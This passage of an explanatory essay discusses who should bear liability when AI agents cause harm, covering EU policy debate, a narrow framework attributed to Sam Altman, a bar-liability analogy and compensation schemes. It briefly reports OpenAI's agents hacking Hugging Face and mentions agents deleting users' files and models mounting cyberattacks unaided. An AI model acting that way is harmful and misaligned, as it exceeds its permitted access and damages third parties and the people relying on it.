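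Others want the companies that make the models to bear more of the cost. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that technology companies should pay for the risks they create, because small businesses and citizens now bear most of them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly imposes safety duties and fines, so it doesn't by itself compensate someone whose files an agent deleted.

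According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a narrower liability framework that would cover only AI companies whose models can mount cyberattacks without human help. He suggested it after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Such companies are easy to find and can afford to pay damages. But if they were liable for everything that other people's harnesses did, they would have a strong reason to block small developers. They also can't supervise a model that runs on somebody's home computer.

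The essay on dri.es suggests a better limit with an example from American law. In many states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, but not for every customer who drives badly. Similarly, a model provider or hosting company could be liable if it kept serving an agent after receiving a credible complaint. The same rule would suit a developer who helps an operator remove a safeguard after learning what that operator plans to do.

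Operators should usually be the first to bear liability, because they choose the task, give the agent its passwords and can switch it off. Interface would move responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. This works well for a company that sells a finished service, but less well for a free harness, where the operator may have chosen the high level of autonomy and the developer has no contact with the running copy. A fair test is who could reasonably have prevented the harm, which for an unsafe default will often be the developer.

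Some victims will still find nobody to sue. The Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for people harmed by defective products when no one is liable or the liable business is insolvent, preferably without using public money. A small levy on commercial model use and server rental could pay for a broader scheme that also covered anonymous agents. Careful users would then subsidise careless ones, so the scheme should recover its payments from the person responsible whenever it can identify them. But it would compensate victims without financially ruining unpaid developers who had taken reasonable care.
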